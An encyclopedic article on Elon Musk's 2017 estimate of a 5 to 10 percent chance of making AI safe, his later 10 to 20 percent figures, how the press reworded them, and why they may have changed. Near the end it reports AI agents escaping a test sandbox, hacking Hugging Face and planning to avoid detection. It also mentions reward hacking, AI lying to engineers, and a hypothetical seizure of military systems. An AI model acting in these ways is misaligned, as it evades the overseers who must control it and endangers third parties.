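# Elon Musk's 2017 estimate of a 5 to 10 percent chance of making AI safe

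## What Musk was reported to have said in 2017, and how it was repeated

In 2017 Elon Musk showed a documentary about artificial intelligence (AI) to the staff of Neuralink, his brain-implant company. Afterwards he gave them his odds on making AI safe: "Maybe there's a five to 10 percent chance of success." The journalist Neil Strauss quoted the remark in a profile of Musk that Rolling Stone published in November 2017, and other outlets repeated it later that month. This chance of success is easy to confuse with the figure people now associate with Musk, a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI "goes bad", which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported in the Fortune article *Elon Musk says there’s a 10% to 20% chance*.

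Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that humans can. Definitions vary a little. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on risk assessment in public life, applies the term to machines that "reach or exceed human cognitive abilities on a wide range of tasks". Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human, or than all humans together. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and P(doom) is the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes one. People often state a P(doom) without saying what they count as doom, by what date, or on what conditions. The expression has appeared in online discussion since at least 2009 but spread widely only in 2023. Musk's 2017 number was an estimate of the chance of making AI safe, so strictly speaking it isn't a P(doom), and his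 listeners probably would not have heard it as one.

### The wording and the witness

The Independent's *AI is highly likely to destroy humans, Elon Musk warns* prints "of making AI safe" in square brackets after the word "success". The brackets mark an editor's addition, but it is unclear whether the editor worked for the magazine or the newspaper. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk warns there’s only a small chance artificial intelligence won’t kill* (2017) and Futurism's *Elon Musk Claims We Only Have a 10 Percent Chance* refer to efforts to make AI safe in their own words, outside the quotation marks. The Christian Post's *Elon Musk Warns That AI Could Destroy Humans* prints the sentence with nothing after "success". The words that all this coverage attributes to Musk therefore mention neither AI nor safety.

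The gloss is probably right, because Musk had just shown a film about AI and two other outlets explain "success" in much the same way. But his listeners worked for a company he had started partly in response to the dangers of AI, so he may have meant the success of what they were building. Even on the usual reading, "safe" is ambiguous. It could mean AI that never turns on people or AI that no small group can monopolise, and Musk worried about both in 2017. None of the four articles gives a deadline for success or a calculation behind the number.

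They are also not four independent witnesses, since the remark comes from Strauss's reporting. In *The Most Important Person of Our Generation*, his announcement of the profile, Strauss wrote that he had spent nine months "in and out of" Musk's world for what became the cover story in the week of Rolling Stone's fiftieth anniversary. He openly admires Musk in the announcement, so he is unlikely to have exaggerated the remark to make Musk look foolish. The announcement also doesn't give an exact date for the remark, which Musk could have made to the Neuralink staff at almost any point in those nine months.

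One detail suggests that Strauss, or someone who talked to him, was in the room. As SiliconANGLE retells it, Musk told the employees to "sleep well", dropped a piece of popcorn into his mouth and started to cough. He then joked that he was going to choke to death on popcorn while talking about threats to humanity. Musk gave his estimate between a film and this joke, as a range and with a "maybe". It was a rough impression, and it would be a mistake to read much into the difference between 5 and 10 percent.

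Musk also hedged in the profile. "I don't have all the answers. Let me be really clear about that," he told Strauss, in a passage that Futurism quotes. He said he was trying to work out which of his actions would make a good future more likely, and he asked for suggestions. Futurism uses the passage to present the warning as one man's opinion, but the caveat is mostly about what to do. Musk does not take back the odds in it or say how sure he was of them.

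### Musk and AI before the profile

When Musk spoke to the Neuralink staff, he had been warning publicly about AI for about three years. In August 2014 he recommended *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and tweeted that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". The business site Emerj treats this as his first direct statement about AI. Leaf (2017), in *Elon Musk Fears A.I*, recalled Musk's 2014 remark about "summoning the demon".

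Musk had also invested in DeepMind, a British AI company. Fortune (2017) traced the investment to the same worry, and quoted him telling the broadcaster CNBC in 2014 that he liked to "keep an eye on" what was happening in AI and was not after a profit. The Independent, drawing on the profile, reported that Musk told the Neuralink staff he had invested in DeepMind to keep an eye on Google's work. The two accounts don't quite fit together, because he invested before Google bought the company. The simplest explanation is that his general wish to watch the field had, by 2017, turned into a worry about Google in particular.

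Musk and other technology entrepreneurs then set up OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit that would develop AI without the dangers. Neuralink followed, and in an April 2017 tweet he described its purpose as "to avoid AI becoming other". It was meant to let people connect their brains directly to computers so that they would not be left behind by machines or at their mercy. Tech Monitor quotes him predicting "a close merger of biological intelligence and digital intelligence", and fearing that otherwise even a benign superintelligence would keep humans as something like house cats. In an interview for Axios' *Elon Musk*, he also said that Neuralink's long-term aim was a "symbiosis" with AI, so that governments and large corporations would not have a monopoly on digital intelligence.

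That fear of monopoly also appears throughout the 2017 profile. Musk told Strauss that Facebook, Google and Amazon "have more information about you than you can remember"; he was less critical of Apple because it seemed to care about privacy. If AGI amounted to an extreme level of power, he asked, should it be "controlled by a few people at Google with no oversight?" For Musk, then, an AI that worked exactly as its owners wished could still be a bad outcome. It is therefore unclear whether he would have counted a well-behaved AGI controlled by Google as a success in his 2017 estimate.

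His fullest public argument that year came on 15 July, at a meeting of US state governors. Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*, reported that Musk called AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization", unlike car accidents, plane crashes, faulty drugs or bad food. Governments usually regulate after the harm is done, and Musk concluded that with AI this would be too late. He also argued that only a regulator can make all companies pause at once, because a company that pauses alone to check its work will hear from shareholders that its rivals are moving faster. One of his examples was an AI that starts a war through hacking and disinformation to raise the value of defence investments. He added that he was "against overregulation for sure".

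The governors' meeting was one of several warnings that summer:

- In June, Musk answered a survey in which AI researchers put human-level machine intelligence at around 2060. Fortune (2022) reproduces his reply, "Probably closer to 2030 to 2040 imo", with the reason that progress is exponential.
- On 11 August he tweeted that AI carried "vastly more risk than North Korea", as Segarra (2017), in *Elon Musk*, reported the next day.
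- Later in August he was among 116 signatories of a letter to the United Nations about autonomous weapons, which Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk and AI Experts Call for Total Ban on Robotic Weapons*, covered.
- In September he named competition over AI as a likely cause of a third world war, a claim that The Next Web (2017) met with some mockery.

Earlier in 2017, before Musk gave the estimate, Facebook head Mark Zuckerberg had called his warnings about AI "pretty irresponsible" and described himself as optimistic about the technology. Articles about the profile brought the exchange up again. Futurism introduced it by saying that experts disagree over Musk's view that safe AI is probably out of reach, as if Zuckerberg were answering the estimate. The coverage includes no reply from him to the estimate itself.

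### What the headlines added

Each outlet had the same short sentence to work with, and each changed it.

The Independent's headline on 24 November described AI as "highly likely to destroy humans". The article opened with the milder claim that Musk believes AI is highly likely to be "a threat to people". Two paragraphs later, it gave a very small chance that humans will be safe from AI systems in the hands of a few major companies. These claims describe three different outcomes, and only the last is close to what Musk said. Even there, the newspaper applied the odds to company-controlled AI, a condition missing from the quotation. The Independent acknowledged that Musk "didn't expand on what sort of threat it could pose", so the article doesn't support the headline's claim of destruction, which was the newspaper's own wording.

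Two days earlier SiliconANGLE had gone further, with a headline giving only a small chance that AI "won't kill us all" and an opening sentence in which Musk says that it probably will. This treats 5 to 10 percent as the chance that anyone survives, which assumes that every failure to make AI safe would kill everyone. Musk's quoted words do not include that assumption. The article also drops "maybe", and it has Musk "go on" from the odds to the danger of a few companies leading the field, as though he had given the staff this reason for his number. The Independent and Futurism report that he made the point about companies to Rolling Stone. The two points may be linked, but the article connects them only by placing them together.

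Futurism's report stayed closest to the event but was the least precise about the figure. Its headline says that "we only have a 10 percent chance of making AI safe". This gets the subject right but drops the lower end of the range and the "maybe", which makes Musk sound more definite than he was and up to twice as hopeful. The body of the article gives the full range. It then explains that making AI safe is hard because developers want systems that can learn without human guidance and because machines lack morals and remorse. Those reasons are the writer's, though a hurried reader could easily take them for Musk's.

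The most unusual reading is in The Christian Post. It keeps "maybe" and the full range, but first says that OpenAI, as a non-profit, "has the cards stacked against it", and that Musk was giving the odds of "his mission to make AI safe". On this reading, the 5 to 10 percent is OpenAI's chance of success, and humanity's chances would be higher because another laboratory could succeed if OpenAI failed. The quoted sentence is vague enough to allow this reading, but there is little reason to trust it. Several of the article's sentences follow The Independent almost word for word, so it looks like a retelling of a retelling. It also says that Musk told OpenAI about his DeepMind investment, while The Independent says he told Neuralink's staff.

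Three of the four articles moved from "we will probably fail to make AI safe" towards "AI will probably destroy us". Part of this shift is ordinary headline writing, and part may come from repeating the number outside the company where Musk gave it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the same thing happening nine years later: inside an AI laboratory, a 10 percent P(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while outsiders hear it as they would if Boeing's head of safety gave those odds for its next aircraft. The outsiders' reaction is reasonable. Musk had told US governors in July 2017 that people "should be really concerned" about AI, so he probably did not mind if they were.

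McCreary's *11 Random Things We Learned About Elon Musk in 'Rolling Stone'* leaves out the 5 to 10 percent estimate, though it includes Musk's dislike of turtlenecks and his behaviour when drunk. Its only item on AI concerns his tweet about a third world war. When Strauss asked about the tweet, Musk answered irritably that tweeting on Ambien, a sleeping pill, is unwise. His answer suggests that some of his offhand statements should not be taken too seriously.

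### Later citations

After November 2017 the estimate seems to have received little attention, even from people who collect such numbers. Aird (2020), who built a database of published estimates of existential risk in connection with the research group Convergence Analysis, has no entry for Musk in its sheets of estimates. Most entries are chances of disaster, but the database also includes chances of success, so the form of Musk's remark does not explain its absence. For example, it lists the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris's estimate of about 30 percent for having good alignment techniques (methods for making AI systems pursue what people intend) by the time they matter. For 2017 it includes a survey of AI experts whose timeline Musk had disputed that June. The experts put the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome from human-level AI at 5 percent, while Musk gave similar numbers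 for the chance of things going well.

AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, a list last updated in December 2023, also omits Musk. It draws heavily on Aird's database and includes only people who work in AI safety, which may be enough to explain the omission. But the list also has a column for what each person was estimating, which would have been hard to fill in for the Neuralink remark.

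More recent works cite Musk for other statements. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gathers warnings from leading figures in AI. It gives percentages for the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and for Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, but for Musk it quotes his "fundamental risk" line to the governors, without a number. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives 10 to 20 percent for Musk in its table of scenarios. *AI Industry Leaders*, the campaign group ControlAI's running list of alarming quotations from the heads of AI companies, has nothing from Musk between his 2014 remark about humanity's biggest existential threat and March 2018, so it omits the 2017 estimate.

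Some book or paper may well cite the 2017 estimate. It is probably missing from these lists for ordinary reasons. Musk made the remark in passing, to employees, and it appeared in a celebrity profile about five years before asking people for their P(doom) became popular. By the time collectors wanted a figure from him, he had given newer ones in a form that fit their tables. One volunteer-edited online table of P(doom) figures, covering about forty people, lists Musk at roughly 10 to 20 percent, without a date or any mention of the earlier estimate.

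## The figures Musk has given since, 2018 to 2026

After the 2017 estimate, Musk seems not to have publicly given another percentage for how AI will turn out until March 2024, more than six years later. Since then he has usually put the chance of a bad outcome at 10 to 20 percent, sometimes giving only one end of that range. The table lists the occasions when a percentage came up. Its last column matters because an interviewer can mention a number, get a vague reply, and leave the audience thinking that Musk gave it.

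| Date and occasion | Chance of the bad outcome | The bad outcome | Time frame | Who brought up the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024, Abundance Summit | About 10 or 20% | AI ends humanity | None | Musk, citing Geoffrey Hinton |
| October 2024, conference in Riyadh | 10 to 20% | AI "goes bad" | None | Apparently Musk |
| February 2025, Joe Rogan's podcast | 20% | "Annihilation" | None | Musk |
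| March 2025, Ted Cruz's podcast | 20%, "maybe" 10% | Killer robots annihilate humanity | Five to ten years | Musk |
| 2025, X Takeover event | 10% | A "situation like Terminator" | None | Apparently Musk |
| July 2026, The Economist | None from Musk | Killer robots end humanity | Ten years, in a follow-up question | The interviewer, who said 10 to 20% |
| September 2026, Chinese state television | 10% | Being "replaced" | About ten years, from the question | Musk |

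### 2018 to 2023: warnings without odds

In September 2018 Musk told the podcaster Joe Rogan that his years of trying to persuade people to slow down and regulate AI had been futile, but he gave no odds.

Musk did give a probability that December, but only for whether OpenAI would be relevant next to Google and DeepMind. In an email to the leaders of OpenAI, which he had left earlier in the year, he put the chance at "0%. Not 1%." without a dramatic change in its execution and resources. OpenAI published the email in 2024. The email concerns whether one laboratory could keep up with a much richer one, and OpenAI could have become irrelevant while Google built perfectly safe AI. The figure could still be mistaken for a gloomier version of the 2017 estimate, especially since The Christian Post had taken that estimate to be about OpenAI's mission. Musk was also arguing that OpenAI needed more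 money, and wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough. OpenAI went on to raise billions, so the condition he attached to the 0% never held and events did not test his forecast.

In 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause, spoke often about the risk, and founded his own AI company, xAI. That May he told CNBC he hoped the chance of AI destroying humanity was small but said it was not zero, a phrase he has used repeatedly since.

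In a November 2023 conversation with Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, Musk said that AI would have "most likely a positive effect" and could end scarcity of goods and services (Fortune, 2023). He then compared it to a genie that grants wishes and remarked that "usually those stories don't end well". Taken literally, the first remark puts the chance of a good outcome above 50 percent and the second puts it below. The first is probably closer to what he believed, since he has repeated it many times and the genie is a figure of speech, but neither remark gives a specific probability.

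### The 10 to 20 percent figure in 2024 and 2025

Musk's later estimate came partly from Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist who left Google in 2023 and began warning about AI. At the Abundance Summit in March 2024, Musk said he probably agreed with Hinton that the chance of AI ending humanity was about 10 or 20 percent. He added that he expected the good scenario to outweigh the bad one. That May, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, he responded on X to an article quoting Hinton's warnings.

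By October Musk was giving the figure without the attribution. At the Future Investment Initiative, a business conference in Riyadh, he said that AI was "most likely going to be great" but that there was a chance, which "could be 10% to 20%, that it goes bad". Damian Reilly's Spectator column *Elon Musk’s AI predictions should terrify us* quotes slightly different words with the same numbers. "Goes bad" is the vaguest outcome Musk has attached to a percentage. He may well have meant extinction, since he also called AI a "significant existential threat" at the event, but the phrase could equally cover a permanent dictatorship or some lesser disaster. He set no date for AI going bad, but he expected it to match any individual human within a year or two, and all humans combined about three years after that.

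Musk gave the next figure on Joe Rogan's podcast. The site muskwiki, which catalogues Musk's statements, matches the episode to a transcript dated 28 February 2025. According to Sportskeeda, Rogan asked whether AI could solve engineering problems such as spacecraft heat shields, and whether there was "potential for a net benefit". Musk said yes and, without being asked about odds or annihilation, put the good outcome at 80 percent and added, "Only 20% chance of annihilation."

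Musk's 20 percent chance of "annihilation" seems to cover every bad outcome, with extinction as the worst case. He went on to say that the future would be either "super awesome or super bad", which leaves out a merely disappointing one. His example of super bad was an all-powerful "woke nanny AI" that executes people for misgendering someone, a tyranny that most people would presumably survive.

His most specific estimate came about two weeks later, in a podcast interview at the White House with the Republican senator Ted Cruz and his co-host Ben Ferguson. This time the hosts named the outcome, asking whether Skynet, the AI that makes war on people in the Terminator films, was real, and how real the prospect was of "killer robots annihilating humanity". Reilly gives the reply as "20 per cent likely, maybe 10 per cent… in five to ten years." The transcript from The Singju Post (2025), which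 dates the episode's premiere to 17 March, has only "Likely, maybe 10%", and then "Actually 10 years" for the time frame.

Reilly's version is almost certainly right. "Likely, maybe 10%" makes little sense as an answer, and in both versions Musk immediately adds that the glass is "80 to 90% full", which fits a risk of 10 to 20 percent. The transcriber probably missed the "20%" and misheard "five to" as "actually".

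Even with the wording settled, the time frame is ambiguous. Musk could have meant a 10 to 20 percent chance that robots annihilate humanity by 2035, or a 10 to 20 percent total risk, with the dangerous period beginning in five to ten years. The second reading fits his other forecasts a little better, because he had just told Rogan that AI would be smarter than all humans combined around 2029 or 2030, which is when the five years would end. On the first reading, there would be further risk after 2035, so his estimate of the total risk would be higher than 10 to 20 percent.

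It would be unwise to rely heavily on the 20 either, because Musk seems to use an 80 to 20 split habitually to mean "mostly". Earlier in the same interview he had described government overspending as "80% waste, 20% fraud", and a few minutes later he attributed the state of the government's books to "80% incompetence and 20% malice".

Reilly's more basic complaint, that nobody can put odds on the behaviour of something more intelligent than all of humanity, goes too far. A weak chess player can't predict a grandmaster's moves but can predict quite confidently who will win. Still, Musk can't foresee what such an AI would do, so his number has to rest on something else, such as a view about how people will train it, and he gave Cruz no such basis.

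Musk gave no percentage at the launch of xAI's Grok 4 chatbot that July. In *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, Hetzner (2025) reports that Musk said AI would most likely be good for humanity. If it wasn't, Musk said, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". He also called the speed of progress "in some ways a little terrifying".

Musk gave numbers again at X Takeover, another event in 2025. PolitiQuote, which collects politicians' statements from video, quotes him as calling the future "80%, maybe 90% likely to be awesome", with a 10 percent chance of a "situation like Terminator". He introduced this with "I think I said", so he was recalling an earlier answer, probably the one to Cruz. The drop from 20 percent to 10 within a few months is no larger than the range he had given Cruz in one answer.

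### The Economist's question in July 2026

The most widely misreported exchange was with Zanny Minton Beddoes, The Economist's editor-in-chief, who interviewed Musk at a Tesla factory in Texas. The Economist published a ten-minute extract, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), on 23 July.

In the transcript of The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk*, Minton Beddoes reminded Musk of the odds he had given on Cruz's podcast the year before, said he now seemed very relaxed, and asked whether he had changed his view. He replied, "I still think there's risk associated with AI and robots. It's not zero." He said he had decided to look on the bright side because he could see no way to stop the technology. She then asked whether there was still a 10 to 20 percent chance that killer robots would end humanity. Musk answered that in the long run everyone is dead, and talked about the heat death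 of the universe.

She tried once more, asking whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had a 10 to 20 percent chance of blowing up and killing him. He began, "Yes, but let's say you can't do anything about it." He may have meant that he would board the rocket, or only that he accepted her point. He then said that people can try to minimise the probability of the bad outcome, but he never said what he thought that probability was.

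Some reports gave a figure that Musk had not stated himself. 新浪网's *AI有20%的概率消灭人类！* (2026), published on the Chinese portal Sina, is headlined "AI has a 20% probability of wiping out humanity!", followed by Musk's name and his advice to enjoy the ride. According to the article itself, the host asked whether the risk was still 10 to 20 percent, and Musk did not deny it. The headline turned the host's question into a forecast and kept only the higher number. The Economist's own write-up, *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, reports that Musk acknowledged "imminent risks" but gives no percentage.

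His failure to object is still weak evidence that he accepted the figure. He had three chances to say that 10 to 20 percent was now too high, and he was willing to push back on how Minton Beddoes described his record. When she brought up his 2023 call for a slowdown, he played it down, saying he had been "one of many signatures". But he answered a question about the next ten years by talking about the end of the universe, so he may simply not have wanted to give a number.

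### September to December 2026

On 9 September Cruz said on the television programme The View that Musk had told him the chance of AI wiping out humanity was 10 to 20 percent. TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026) places the conversation on Cruz's podcast "back in January", which makes the estimate sound new, but it came from the March 2025 interview. TMZ repeats the same "5 to 10 years", and Creepy Catalog's *Ted Cruz Went on ‘The View’* gives the correct month. Creepy Catalog wrongly credits Musk with the remark that any killer robots had better be American, which The Singju Post's transcript attributes to an interviewer. Cruz's appearance brought the figure to a new audience but added nothing to what Musk had said eighteen months before.

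Musk himself joked about the subject that month. When asked about fears of AI at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles, he said that we are all going to die anyway, according to *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka tehdidine esprili yanıt*, from the Turkish state broadcaster TRT Haber. He had given The Economist much the same reply.

He was more forthcoming on 23 September, in an interview with the finance channel of Chinese state television. The reporter asked what daily life would be like in ten years, with a billion humanoid robots in the world, and how ordinary people should adapt. Musk gave probabilities without being asked for them, as he had with Rogan. In the Chinese text that 央视财经 (2026) published, he said he would concentrate on the optimistic prospect, which had a 90 percent probability, but that people could not ignore the 10 percent risk of being "replaced" (被替代) and must take AI safety very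 seriously.

"Replaced" is softer than "annihilation", but Musk probably meant that AI would displace humanity itself. The Chinese verb can also describe a worker who loses a job to a machine, and the question about adapting to robots supports that reading, but the rest of his answer makes it unlikely. In his optimistic 90 percent, robots look after elderly parents, teach children and eventually do every task people can think of, while money loses most of its meaning. If machines take over the work even in the good future, losing jobs can't be what makes the other 10 percent bad. The text is a translation, so its wording may be the broadcaster's choice.

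Musk was vague again a month later, in the first episode of The Builders, a podcast that his biographer Walter Isaacson launched on 23 October. In the selections translated in *马斯克最新访谈*, from the Chinese technology site TMTPost (钛媒体), Isaacson told Musk that he seemed to swing between calling AI an existential threat and joining in. Musk said that AI did have "some" probability of being such a threat, but that since he could not stop it, he preferred taking part to watching. The selections contain no percentage for AI.

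Musk has also given a figure for the chance that people live in a computer simulation. He recalled asking a leading physicist and a leading computer scientist at a dinner how likely this was. The physicist said 0 percent and the computer scientist said 100, so Musk settled on about 50. He was at least half joking, but his method of taking a number from people who ought to know resembles his use of Hinton's estimate in 2024.

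In early December, *Маск* (Ведомости, 2026), a short item in the Russian business daily Vedomosti, reported Musk as saying that there is always a chance that a natural disaster, a world war or AI will bring humanity to the brink of extinction. Its summary gives no probability for any of the three. The 10 percent he gave Chinese television in September appears to be his latest figure.

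## Whether the figures conflict, and why they changed

Musk's estimates of a 5 to 10 percent chance of making AI safe and a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI annihilates humanity can both be right. They conflict only if failing to make AI safe would probably lead to annihilation, and Musk has never said how likely he thinks that is.

### The arithmetic

A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given that another has happened. If one driver in ten skids on an icy bend, and one in five of those who skid goes on to crash, then 2 percent of drivers skid and crash. The same multiplication works for AI. Assuming that safe AI never causes a catastrophe, the chance of one is:

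P(someone builds powerful AI) × P(it is not safe, given that someone builds it) × P(catastrophe, given that it is not safe)

The 2017 estimate gives only the middle term, 90 to 95 percent. If powerful AI is certain to arrive, a total risk of 10 percent requires unsafe AI to end in catastrophe about 11 percent of the time (0.10/0.95), and a total risk of 20 percent requires about 22 percent (0.20/0.90). Somebody who thought that most unsafe AI would be survivable could therefore hold both of Musk's views at once. If the chance of anyone building powerful AI were only 80 percent, the range would rise to roughly 13 to 28 percent, and the views would still be consistent.

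At the other extreme, "not safe" means annihilation. On that reading, Musk's 2017 estimate was a 90 to 95 percent chance that AI kills everyone, and he has changed his mind a great deal since. The change is clearer in odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so 90 percent is odds of 9 to 1. His odds of annihilation were between 9 and 19 to 1 in favour in 2017 and are now between 4 and 9 to 1 against, a fall by a factor of between 36 (9 × 4) and 171 (19 × 9).

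If half of all failures were catastrophic, the 2017 estimate would imply a risk of about 45 to 48 percent, at least double the later figure.

Musk did none of this arithmetic, and he never defined "success" or "goes bad". The formula also leaves out one of his worries in 2017, that a few people at Google would control an obedient AI. If he counted that AI as safe, then safe AI can also cause a catastrophe, and the formula needs another term for that risk. In 2023, Yoshua Bengio explained how he reached his own figure of about 20 percent. His inputs included a 50 percent chance of human-level AI within a decade, and a chance of more than 50 percent that AI, or people using it, would then turn against humanity on a large scale. Musk gave no inputs that a critic could dispute in this way.

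### Whether the question changed

The simplest explanation is that in 2017 Musk was estimating the chance of making AI safe, not the chance that AI would wipe people out.

Musk has also given chances for the good outcome, and the 80 percent he gave Rogan is much closer to a "chance of success". For both that figure and the 2017 estimate to be right, unsafe AI would have to turn out well most of the time, not just be survivable.

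His recent remarks about control suggest how he might believe this. In an early 2026 interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Musk said it would be foolish to assume that people could keep control of AI once there was a million times more silicon intelligence than biological intelligence. That July he told The Economist that humans were unlikely to be in charge in ten years, any more than chimpanzees are now. He still expects the future to be good, provided the AI has good values. If "safe" meant "under human control" in 2017, his optimism about the outcome doesn't contradict the 5 to 10 percent estimate, and he might give a lower figure today.

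In that case, the change would be in his opinion of life without control. In 2017 he feared that even a benign superintelligence would keep people as house cats. In July 2026 Minton Beddoes reminded him that he had once said humans would be pet Labradors at best. "Well, Labradors are pretty happy creatures," he replied. He was joking, but he went on to recommend Iain Banks's Culture novels as the best picture of an AI future he had read. In those books, vastly superior machines look after people. Minton Beddoes objected that the humans in them have little agency, and Musk answered that they have it "in their small way".

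This probably explains part of the change, although it relies on a definition of "safe" that Musk may not have had in mind. It also suggests that he lowered his standard for a good result more than he revised his forecast.

### Whether evidence changed his mind

Musk could also have changed his estimate because he learned something. Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability, the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. If "not safe" means annihilation, Musk would have needed evidence at least 36 times as probable in a world where AI turns out well as in one where it kills everyone. That is very strong evidence to get from the years 2017 to 2024, but AI developed in ways few people had predicted, and a person could reasonably have become more hopeful.

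But Musk doesn't describe himself as surprised. When Minton Beddoes said she found the development of AI mind-blowing, he replied that it was "pretty much happening as I thought it would". He was talking about what AI can do, not its safety, but he didn't mention any discovery that had reassured him.

Instead, he offers the theory that a curious, truth-seeking AI will foster humanity. He explained it most fully to Patel. xAI's mission is to understand the universe, and he argued that an AI with that goal has to value accuracy, because a deluded mind understands nothing. It should also want intelligence to spread, and want to see what becomes of humanity, since people are more interesting than rocks. Killing everyone would free up enough material for only slightly more robots, and all the information that humanity contains would be lost. Musk thinks the danger comes from training an AI to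 say things it does not believe, which could drive it insane.

Patel was not convinced, and raised three problems:

- Scientists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union sought the truth about physics while working for murderous governments. Musk replied that people trapped in a system need not believe in it. That may be so, but the governments still got their weapons.
- An AI might find something else more interesting than people. Musk's comparison with rocks and identical robots doesn't deal with this, because an AI could also build robots that differ from one another.
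- An AI can earn its rewards in training by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. It could be right about the laws of physics and still lie to the engineers who check its work. Musk said that reality is the best verifier, and that better tools for looking inside an AI's "mind" would help to catch deception.

In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz adds that if an AI only wants to know where humanity is going, the easiest answer to bring about is "nowhere". This seems right, because Musk's argument requires an AI that wants humanity to flourish, not just one that wants to understand it.

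Musk is modest about the theory. "These things are only probabilities, they're not certainties," he told Patel, and he did not promise that Grok would stick to its mission. The theory also mainly concerns one company's AI. In July 2026 Musk named Anthropic as the current leader and thought there was a good chance that Chinese companies would lead at some point. Unless these other companies adopt his approach, it can't do much to lower the total risk.

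The most concrete evidence Musk has cited points towards more danger. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At the All-In Summit on 15 September, Musk said the agents had targeted Hugging Face for a week and gained administrator access to OpenAI's servers before OpenAI noticed, according to the abridged Chinese transcript in 李's *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*. The agents' written reasoning included plans to avoid detection. Musk concluded that any sufficiently intelligent model seems to try to escape its limits, and that the risk could grow exponentially as models improve.

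The host asked how AI hackers could lead to everyone being dead. Musk suggested an AI might take control of military systems and launch a weapon. The host pointed out that such systems are not connected to the internet, and Musk replied that they presumably still get software updates.

Eight days later he gave Chinese state television 10 percent, the bottom of his usual range. If he were changing the figure in response to evidence, the evidence from that month should have raised it, so evidence is the weakest of the four explanations.

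### Whether his attitude changed

Musk's account, in the interview with The Economist, is mostly about his attitude. He chose to look on the bright side because he thought nobody could stop AI. He also blamed himself a little. He had helped to create OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, and the founders of Anthropic then came out of OpenAI, so his attempt to make AI safer had ended up speeding it up. Every option seemed to lead to faster development. He said he could be sad about it or "join the club".

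This fits the course of his career quite well, from years of public warnings to the founding of xAI. He also said in the interview that he can go from exhilaration to terror within a day, which suggests that his feelings are unstable. He gave the 2017 estimate to Neuralink staff straight after a documentary about AI, so he may well have been feeling gloomy at the time.

Deciding to be cheerful may be sensible when you can't escape a risk, but it isn't a reason to think a disaster less likely. If nobody can stop AI, the first term of the formula rises to 100 percent, and the total risk rises with it. Musk partly recognised this, because in the same answer he insisted that the risk was "not zero".

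At one point he went further than resignation, saying he sometimes thinks people probably shouldn't press a stop button even if there were one, because the most likely outcome is "incredible abundance for all". This is a prediction, so a change of mood can't justify it.

Daily changes in mood also don't explain why his figures have been so steady since 2024. If each number reflected how he felt that day, he should occasionally have said 50 percent. He more likely remembers the number and repeats it. His attitude explains his tone in 2026 better than it explains the drop from the 2017 estimate. He had also been using the 10 to 20 percent figure for more than two years before he gave this account of himself.

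### Whether his interests changed

A more suspicious reading is that Musk sounds more optimistic because he now has a great deal to sell. When he gave the 10 to 20 percent figure in Riyadh in October 2024, xAI had already raised $6 billion that year and was in talks to raise more at a valuation of about $40 billion, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. By July 2026 xAI was part of SpaceX, which had just sold shares to the public. The Economist remarked that optimism "conveniently serves his own interests".

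SpaceX also earns money from its competitors' progress. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* (2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing, and its *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) reports that the total could reach $120.5 billion.

Musk's reasoning can look self-serving even when he is pessimistic. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, relays a report that Musk told employees of Cursor, a coding company SpaceX had bought, that AI will inevitably become impossible to control and that SpaceX therefore had to build it first. Landymore finds this incoherent, because it shouldn't matter who builds an AI that nobody can control. That is a little unfair, because on Musk's theory the builder chooses the AI's starting values, and those might last after control is lost.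 But the theory is also very convenient for Musk, since he owns an AI company.

One problem with interests as an explanation is that a seller doesn't need a low risk estimate. Frightening claims about a product can make it sound powerful. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that both companies called for a global slowdown in the same fortnight that they released new flagship models and filed to sell shares. It would also be odd to volunteer a 20 percent chance of annihilation if the aim were to reassure investors.

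Second, Musk also had interests in 2017. He was a founder and backer of OpenAI, and by OpenAI's account he left the following year partly because he wanted to build a competing AI company within Tesla. A bleak estimate was also a good way to motivate Neuralink's employees. He therefore had an incentive to be pessimistic in 2017 and optimistic after 2023, and his estimates were consistent with both. This is suggestive, but two estimates are too few to establish a pattern.

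Musk's response to Anthropic's Dario Amodei seems at first to count against the suspicious reading. In September 2026 Amodei published an essay asking the leading developers to leave more time between major advances so that they could test new models properly. *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) explains that he did not ask for a halt. Musk responded within hours. His words, quoted in the headline of *'Dario is right'* (Bates, 2026), appeared to support a policy that would slow down his own company.

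He soon narrowed the endorsement. At the All-In Summit he said he had perhaps said too much, and that his attempt to clarify the post on X had attracted far less attention. He had meant that AI was now very dangerous. 澎湃新闻's *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026) likewise reports that he agreed about the risk but did not accept Amodei's whole plan for a slowdown and regulation.

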